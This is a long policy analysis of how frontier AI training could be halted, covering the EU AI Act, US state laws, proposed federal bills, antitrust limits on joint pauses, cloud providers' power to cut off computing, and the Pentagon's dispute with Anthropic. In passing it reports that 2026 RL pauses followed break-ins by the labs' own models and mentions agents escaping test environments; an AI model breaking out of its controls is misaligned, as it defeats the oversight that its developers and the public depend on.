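Two frontier labs were under government limits at the same time, from 26 June until Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Both limits restricted access to models. Officials did not ask either company to stop pretraining or RL, and neither is known to have stopped training.

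The limits also fall far short on the third question. Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days, and OpenAI's preview lasted 13.

The June episode does much better on the fourth question than the stops the two companies chose later that summer. Anthropic publicly named a government order as the cause, and Lutnick confirmed he had lifted it. OpenAI's case is less clear because the company cited a government request, while a White House official denied that OpenAI needed anyone's permission.

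Outsiders could also confirm much of what happened. Reporters obtained Lutnick's letters, and millions of customers could see that Fable 5 was no longer available. But outsiders could not have observed whether Anthropic's training chips were running.

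## Laws that could stop a training run, and laws against agreeing to stop

The main AI laws in force at the start of December 2026 regulate what labs release and disclose, and none expressly lets an official stop a training run. Anthropic's chief executive proposed such a power that autumn. Labs could instead agree to stop together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

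### Europe can withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company trains it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the leading models are almost certainly above that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

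The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 93 lets it request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

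The Commission would probably move more slowly than the US Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June. It would normally evaluate the model and talk to the developer first. But the Act sets no maximum length for a restriction, so one could easily last more than 90 days.

The Commission mostly can't regulate training, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A lab could train a new model in Texas for a year, and the Commission's main power would be to keep the finished model out of Europe. Models already on sale are a harder case, since labs often keep training them. The Commission might argue that reducing a serious risk requires pausing further RL on such a model. Nobody has tested that argument, and a lab could respond by leaving the European market.

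### What the states require

Amodei counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says Anthropic supported all three because the risks were still too unclear for stricter rules. Such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but don't require a permit to train.

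California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

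SB 53 could still affect training indirectly, since a large developer has to follow its own framework. If a lab promised in its framework to stop training at a certain level of risk, California could fine it for continuing. The lab could avoid the fine by changing the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy the law, states that the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It also provides for continued development of models whose risk is acceptable, but doesn't commit OpenAI to stop training the others. The commitment to pause development at a "Critical" level is in a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also keeps two documents, and thezvi complains that the company has shown it will submit one framework for the law and another "for real".

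### Federal bills and the White House Accord

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most drastic federal bill. It would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar describes this as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Whether such a ban would stop any current training run depends on how the law defines "superintelligent" and whether an official can apply that definition before a model is finished.

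The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to a licensing scheme. Developers of the largest models would have to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. The main penalty is for deploying without taking part, so a lab could presumably keep training while it waited. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

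The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press. The companies were Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and all five American frontier labs. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

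The accord does not limit training, but it could help outsiders verify a later halt if the auditors have enough access to see what a lab's chips are doing. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators.

Prosecutors may also give the accord some informal weight. On 3 December the Justice Department issued a memo on corporate use of AI that cites the accord's call for rigorous internal controls. But *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department also said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment. It will prosecute crimes that involve AI, which does not include deciding whether a lab may start its next run.

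### Amodei's proposal to block training

In June, Amodei wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. Outside testers would assess the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He thought tougher measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but didn't want to design them yet.

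By 30 November he wanted regulators to be able to block training too. Diario TI describes his outline for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds. If a model passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety, the government could block its training or deployment.

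Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. Labs keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed cap in FLOP gradually stops matching the danger. But nobody can check before a run begins whether a model will cross a capability threshold, and the limit in the 2023 open letter had the same weakness. Labs would therefore have to test models during training, and regulators would need the power to stop a run midway.

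He hasn't suggested where the thresholds should be, but he welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. thezvi doubts that the tests and risk reports would constrain labs. He expects that xAI or Meta could game a required risk report if they wanted to, and thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could too.

A stop that lasted until safety caught up could go on for much more than 90 days, but it might not produce a joint halt, because labs would reach the threshold at different times. Suppose the leading lab had to stop on 1 January and the next lab reached the threshold on 1 April. Their stops would overlap for more than 90 days only if the leader remained blocked until about the end of June.

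### The waiting period

Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He accepts AI helping with this work but thinks it would be dangerous for a model to build its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to the proposal, reports that he compares the speed limit to a control rod in a reactor.

Under the proposal, a lab that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The lab could use the model for safety work in the meantime. This is a longer, mandatory version of the 14-day rule that Anthropic has adopted for itself.

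Training doesn't have to stop during the wait. If a lab finishes model B on 1 March and faces a 90-day wait, it can't use B to write the training code for model C until 30 May. But it could start pretraining C on 2 March with help from its engineers and the older model A. All of its training chips could be busy for the full 90 days.

The rule would most affect a lab that had automated nearly all of its research. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, the lab could complete at most about four generations a year. If building each model took another 60 days, it could complete between two and three. Today's labs would probably lose less. If the new model sped up research by 10%, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's 14-day rule, a lab would lose about nine days of work during a 90-day wait. If the model doubled the speed of research, the lab would lose 90 days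 of work.

Lawmakers would have to define at least two things. One is "much more capable", since a lab might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The other is what counts as using a model to build the next one. If that included the attempts a model makes during its own RL, the wait would stop RL on the newest model, possibly for 90 days or longer, though RL on other models could continue.

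The laws and proposals compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Can it stop training? | Who decides | How long a limit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Companies selling general-purpose models in Europe | Generally no; it can restrict or withdraw a model | European Commission | No fixed maximum |
| State transparency laws | Large frontier developers | No | The lab, within its own framework | No power to impose a stop |
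| White House Accord | Six signatories | No | Each company | Voluntary |
| Risk Evaluation Act, a bill | Developers of the largest models | No; it restricts deployment | Department of Energy runs the tests | Until the developer complies |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers of superintelligent AI | Possibly, depending on the definition | Depends on the final law | Permanently |
| Amodei's blocking powers, proposed | Frontier companies | Yes | Regulators; a qualified agency sets thresholds | Possibly until safety improves |
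| Amodei's waiting period, proposed | Frontier companies | No; it restricts use of a finished model | The law, with extensions by an agency | 60 to 90 days at first |

### Objections to a power over training

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. This objection is serious because in June the Commerce Department shut off two of Anthropic's models without showing the public its evidence.

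Amodei had partly answered this in his June essay, which limited the blocking power to four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It also allowed the government to authorise and inspect private testers, so that one agency would not have to do all the testing. A power over training would need stronger protection, such as a quick appeal to a court.

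Le Pogam also thinks that rules aimed at labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. That would protect most start-ups, but a company would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor, and would then have to meet safety standards designed around firms with much larger safety teams.

Other critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for in his essays. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden state laws, but Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Both sets of critics could be right if the final law required a lot of paperwork but rarely stopped anyone.

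The proposed law would bind American labs but not Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker points to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, which was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. That small gap suggests that a long stop would put American labs at a disadvantage, though a single index is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

Amodei would combine the rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks it is even larger than Amodei does. Amodei estimates the lead at six to 12 months at most, so a 90-day halt to training would use up at least a quarter to a half of it. The waiting period would usually use up less of the lead, because training would continue.

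### When stopping together is illegal

Labs don't need a new law to stop training, but they may break antitrust law if they agree to stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two standards courts use to judge such agreements.

Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means a court doesn't ask whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. These include price fixing and agreements that do nothing except limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. If labs were sued over a joint halt, the outcome would probably depend on which standard the court applied.

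A joint halt looks a lot like a limit on output. The labs could respond that they were still selling their existing models and had stopped training only to make the next ones safe. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned competitive bidding, claiming that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was bad for safety.

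One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this case may prevent courts from weighing competitive harm against safety. Others on the panel think the rule of reason can accommodate legitimate cooperation. Labs would have a better chance under that standard if the restriction were a small, necessary part of a joint safety project. For example, they might agree to test a new kind of model together and pause its training until the tests were complete. Stopping all frontier training for 90 days would be much harder to defend on those grounds.

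Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timeline. The second is much safer legally, but it would produce a joint halt only if each lab separately decided to stop.

European law carries a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Labs that held back a technology for safety would have a more sympathetic motive, but the case shows that an agreement to limit technical progress can be a cartel even without price fixing.

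### Separate decisions to stop

Two labs can stop in the same week without breaking antitrust law if each decides alone. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes a company that sets the pace of its own model development from competitors that coordinate a slowdown. The overlapping RL pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 look like separate decisions, since each pause followed break-ins by that company's own models.

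Courts can infer a secret agreement from circumstances, though similar behaviour alone isn't enough. They ask whether the companies had chances to talk, and whether each acted in a way that made business sense only if its rivals did the same. In their July letter, the labs' employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If several labs stopped together, a plaintiff could quote the letter as evidence that none would have stopped alone.

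*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow down, and that this agreement was made mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

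There is little public evidence of an agreement, since Amodei's essay contained no date or limit that the others could have accepted. The plaintiffs may find more in private records. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Talking about safety is generally lawful, but a conversation about when to stop training would help the plaintiffs' case.

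Antitrust law may partly explain why no lab has promised to stop training if named rivals do the same. If a lab made that offer and a rival accepted, the two would have something very close to the kind of agreement the Sherman Act prohibits. Asking Congress to stop all the labs would be safer, because the law protects genuine lobbying, even by competitors acting together.

### What the antitrust agencies have said

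Companies had little official guidance on working together when the labs began to discuss pacing. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) recounts that the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, asked for views on replacing them. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

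In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would continue to act against unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). After Amodei's September essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said more bluntly that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the labs might be trying to protect themselves from competitors.

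Stanley Woodward, who by then led the antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. His department was considering an update to its 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information, under which companies could generally exchange technical details of threats. An equivalent policy for AI could let labs tell each other how an agent escaped its test environment. As Mondaq points out, the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development.

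Former officials also saw little need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. That is reassuring for labs that want to share test results, but it doesn't help much with a joint halt, because the dispute would be over whether the halt was legitimate.

The labs' requests vary in scope. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on making its safety practices credible. But in October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

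### What a waiver or a statute could do

A lab that wanted to join a halt could describe the plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which would state whether the department currently intended to challenge the plan. A halt with a start date, an end date and a list of the affected runs would be specific enough to suit this procedure well. Several experts on the Chamber's panel favoured such letters, or similar guidance, over an exemption.

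A letter from the department wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, although courts might find its reasoning persuasive. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can normally recover three times their losses. An informal waiver wouldn't stop these suits either, because an agency can decline to bring its own case but can't cancel a right that Congress gave to others.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already reduces the antitrust risk of some joint research. Courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and those that notify the government face only single damages. Holland & Knight considers the Act partial protection for pacing agreements. Congress designed it for companies that do research together, so it fits joint safety testing much better than an agreement to stop training.

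The Defense Production Act may offer a stronger route. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. The administration would also have to treat a halt as a matter of national defence, which seems unlikely while Trump opposes slowing AI down.

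Congress could also pass an exemption just for AI safety that protects the labs from both private and government lawsuits. Lawmakers could limit it to halts of a fixed length that outside evaluators confirm. But Senator Hawley, who wants stricter testing of AI, said there was "no world" in which he would support letting such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Almost all of the Chamber's panel opposed one too. One member warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

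If the government instead ordered each lab to stop, the labs could all comply without agreeing with one another. This would not violate the Sherman Act, even if they had lobbied for the order together. But if they privately agreed to continue the halt after the order expired, they could face an antitrust case.

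## Cloud providers and the power to cut off computing

A government that wanted to stop a lab could order the lab's cloud provider, the company that rents it computing in data centres, to cut it off. A cloud provider could also refuse to serve a lab for its own reasons. Both are forms of cloud gating, which can only stop labs that rent their computing.

### Who owns the machines

Google is the least exposed of the five American frontier labs. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and trains its Gemini models on them in its own data centres. SpaceXAI trains mainly on its own machines around Memphis, Tennessee, and has enough of them to be one of Anthropic's suppliers. Meta builds most of its data centres but also rents computing capacity. In 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

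OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies for most of their computing. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud as it grew, and in 2025 it added large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Anthropic has trained on Amazon's and Google's chips and has also bought capacity from Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

| Lab | Main sources of computing | What suppliers could stop by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own chips and data centres | Very little |
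| SpaceXAI | Its own data centres | Very little |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, some rented | Work on the rented machines |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon | Most training, if the main suppliers all refused |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI | Most training, if the main suppliers all refused |

Cloud providers could therefore halt training at two of the five labs at most. Two would be enough to meet the first part of the test, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could keep training. The providers would also benefit from cutting off a rival, since Google and SpaceXAI sell models that compete with Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft develop models too. If they agreed together to refuse a lab, they would risk an antitrust case for a group boycott.

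### How a provider could end a run

The quickest way for a cloud provider to cut off a lab's computing is to suspend its account. Amazon's standard customer agreement has long let it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use creates a security risk or exposes Amazon to liability. Amazon can also end the agreement to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so even an informal request might be enough. Labs that spend billions negotiate their own contracts, which may protect them better.

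When a provider suspends a lab's account, the running jobs stop, but the lab doesn't necessarily lose its work. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights. A lab that can retrieve a recent checkpoint loses perhaps a few hours of training. It can continue elsewhere if it has enough suitable chips, though moving between Amazon's chips and Google's would mean adapting a lot of code. If the only checkpoints are in the suspended account, the lab may have to start again.

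A provider could also keep serving the lab but withhold the next batch of chips, which would delay a planned run without interrupting the current one. Or it could release the chips only after the lab met a condition, such as a security audit.

If the government ordered a provider to cut off a lab, the provider would have no choice. Officials would have to deal with only a handful of companies, which could cut off the lab without its cooperation. The Defense Production Act offers an indirect route by letting the government put its own orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. If officials claimed enough of a provider's chips this way, a lab could lose the ones it was training on, although the law is meant to secure supplies for the government, not to stop research.

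Providers have cut off customers before. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts, giving it about a day's notice, and Parler was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. In both cases the provider was under heavy public pressure and had little revenue at stake, whereas a frontier lab is a far larger customer.

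### Why a provider would seldom refuse

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of at least $11 billion a year. If Amazon refused service for 90 days and Anthropic didn't have to pay for that time, Amazon would lose about $2.7 billion at that rate. SpaceXAI would lose more than $9 billion once its contract was at full capacity. Either company might rent the chips to someone else, but its other customers would then know that it might cut them off too.

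Several suppliers own part of the labs they would be cutting off. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and so has Google. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in 2025. A long cutoff would reduce the value of these stakes as well as the suppliers' income from selling computing.

Long contracts also make refusal legally risky. A provider that suspended a lab without good grounds could owe it damages, and the claim might be very large if the lab lost a training run or a product launch. A government order would give the provider a defence that it would lack if it acted on its own safety concerns.

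SpaceXAI has the most mixed motives of any supplier. It earns billions from Anthropic but also competes with it directly, and might benefit from a three-month setback to Anthropic's training. But Anthropic has three other large suppliers, so SpaceXAI alone could probably disrupt that training but not halt it.

### The Defense Department's ban

The US government came closest to cutting off a frontier lab's cloud computing in February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic accepted most of these uses but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

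On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

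Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X. Hegseth added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth didn't mention cloud providers, but his words clearly included them, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and renting chips to Anthropic is commercial activity. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote on X that the ban was "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude", because Amazon and Google could no longer host it. Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) reports his reasoning that Anthropic needs large cloud providers to train and serve its models.

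Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, likewise said the ban would effectively stop Anthropic from working with Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and later joined OpenAI, went further in Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026). He called the ban "attempted corporate murder" and said Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

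The ban also conflicted with Hegseth's requirement that Anthropic keep serving the department for up to six months. Claude was part of Maven, a military intelligence system that runs on Amazon's cloud. If Amazon had immediately ended all business with Anthropic, the department might have lost that service.

The formal notice that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar view, and Microsoft continued to work with Anthropic on other projects. Google and Amazon also kept offering Claude to customers for non-defence work. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin chose to look for other models, but it was a customer of Anthropic and didn't supply it with computing.

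No cloud provider is known to have cut off Anthropic's training. The providers may have concluded that the wider ban was unlawful or a negotiating tactic. They also had money at stake with both the government and Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which is capped at $9 billion over several years. Anthropic later committed to spend an average of more than $9 billion a year with Amazon alone. But Amazon has other government business, and a longer standoff would have put more pressure on the providers to cut Anthropic off.

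### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had been in place for 27 days, so even if every provider had obeyed it, the interruption would have been well short of 90 days.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and hadn't given it a fair chance to respond. Section 3252, the law Hegseth had cited, lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems, but not order contractors to stop all business with that supplier. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that no statute authorized the wider ban.

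The government had argued that nobody should take the ban literally, since Hegseth lacked the power to impose it. Lin rejected this because the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban informally by declining to give new work to any company that defied Hegseth. The same pressure could work on a cloud provider without any published order, and to outsiders it might look as if the provider had run short of chips for one customer.

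Defense One also quoted Anthony Kuhn, a lawyer who thought contractors could face lawsuits from Anthropic if they obeyed an unlawful ban. A cloud provider would have to choose between losing military contracts and paying damages to a lab. That gives providers a reason to ask for a formal order, with a legal basis they can show to a court, before cutting off a lab.

Anthropic lost the other case. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion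 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252, but held that the 2018 law, unlike Section 3252, doesn't require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought both laws require one.

This ruling doesn't restore the ban on commercial activity. The 2018 law allows the department to exclude Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor, and to stop other contractors from using its products in work for the department. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), whether that restriction covers a contractor's general administrative work will depend on the case. Amazon might therefore have to keep Claude out of a military project. But Amazon doesn't use Anthropic's products when it rents chips to the company, so the designation shouldn't stop Anthropic from training on those chips.

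On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

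If the government won on rehearing, it would still have no law for cutting off a lab's computing. But the win would preserve a broad view of what counts as a supply chain risk, which might apply to cloud companies themselves. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a provider would count as one if it threatened to shut off the government's service over unpaid bills.

### Proposals to identify cloud customers

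A cloud provider can enforce a rule about who trains what only if it knows who its customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any that trained a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The department could then forbid or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries, which would give it the power to stop those customers from training models on American clouds.

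The proposal had not become a final rule by the end of 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the training reports in January 2025. The identity checks rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still pursue them separately.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. In guidance from May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that providing computing to train a model may require a licence if the provider knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the department clearer power over remote access in general.

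All of these measures concern foreign customers, so they wouldn't let an official order Amazon to stop a training run by Anthropic. They could, however, make it harder for a Chinese lab to train on American-controlled chips while American labs were halted, which would weaken one of the main objections to a halt.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud companies could take on a wider role as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They would secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers' computing, verify who those customers are and what kind of work they are doing, and enforce the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers and report suspicious payments.

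The proposal tries to do this without letting the provider read a lab's data or code. The provider already knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, since it bills for them. Patterns of network traffic and power use can help to distinguish a large training run from inference. It can then estimate the size of the run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds.

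Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 chips rented from a cloud provider, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run passes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, after about 29 days. The provider wouldn't know the 40% exactly. If the true share were between 30% and 50%, the run would pass the threshold between day 23 and day 39. That estimate is precise enough to warn a regulator in time, but the lab could dispute a shutdown timed to the exact day.

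A lab could hide the size of a training run by splitting it between two cloud providers, unless someone combined their records. The larger gap is that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use their own data centres. A regulator would have to impose the same duties on those data centres, with each company reporting on itself. Otherwise, the rules would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not their three main American rivals.

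### A gate or a shortage

A lab can lack computing because of a shortage or a gate. In a shortage, the provider has no chips or power to spare, or the equipment has failed. With a gate, the provider could supply the lab but refuses or sets a condition. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the training run could go ahead tomorrow if the provider or an official changed their mind.

Chip shortages are common. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of chips and would have to stagger access. Hardware in large clusters also fails often. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, nearly eight a day, but the cluster spent over 90% of its time on useful training. A serious power failure might stop a site for days, but the lab would try to restart as soon as it could.

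Disappointing results can delay a model too. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Google reportedly postponed the launch of its first top-end Gemini model in 2023 after the model had trouble with some non-English requests. Musk moved his target for xAI's Grok 5 from the end of 2025 into 2026, but a missed target alone doesn't show whether the model, the software or the machines were late. There is no evidence that a cloud provider or government withheld computing in any of these cases.

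Labs also rewrite their training software, sometimes in the middle of a project. That can delay a run for weeks even when chips are available and nobody has refused access to them. The delay would have a technical cause, even if the company later described it as caution.

Electricity is a harder case because governments and grid operators make decisions about it. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new users of power, including data centres, to be ready for the grid operator to disconnect them in an emergency. This is a government power to switch off a training site, but it exists to prevent blackouts, and a disconnection would normally last hours. If the operator stopped approving new grid connections, data centres already running would continue, but a lab that had planned its next training run for an unfinished site would have to wait or find room elsewhere.

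A pause in grid approvals could therefore delay construction for several labs by more than 90 days without halting training at any of them. It would count as the government blocking training only if a lab had the chips ready, couldn't run them anywhere else, and publicly named the missing approval as the reason.

### The cost of 90 idle days

A lab that rents 100,000 chips for 90 days pays for 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a typical price in 2025 for the generation of chips then in wide use, that comes to $432 million. Newer chips at $4 an hour would cost $864 million.

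Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is a better guide to what a leading lab pays in late 2026. At full capacity, 90 days under the contract cost more than 20 times the $432 million. Anthropic presumably uses some of that capacity for inference, so halting training would idle only part of it.

The lab loses the use of its rented chips, but the rent isn't an additional expense because the lab would have paid it anyway. A lab that owns its chips pays no rent but still loses part of their useful life. If each chip costs $40,000 to buy and install and lasts five years, 100,000 of them lose about $197 million in value over 90 days.

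Moving the chips to inference recovers some of this. Suppose the lab uses 75,000 of the 100,000 chips to serve customers and would otherwise have rented that capacity at $2 per chip-hour. It saves $324 million, and the wasted rent falls to $108 million. The saving depends on demand. If the lab was already meeting its customers' demand, it would have little use for the extra chips, though it could lower its prices or let its own researchers use more computing.

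Inference can't replace the model the lab would have trained. If a lab is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and stops for 90 days while the rival carries on at the same pace, it ends up 30 days behind. Its income from inference may then fall as customers move to newer models.

How much ground a lab loses to competitors depends on which others stop. If all five American labs halted on the same day and restarted together, they would keep roughly the same order among themselves, though each would still owe rent. Developers in China could use the 90 days to catch up.

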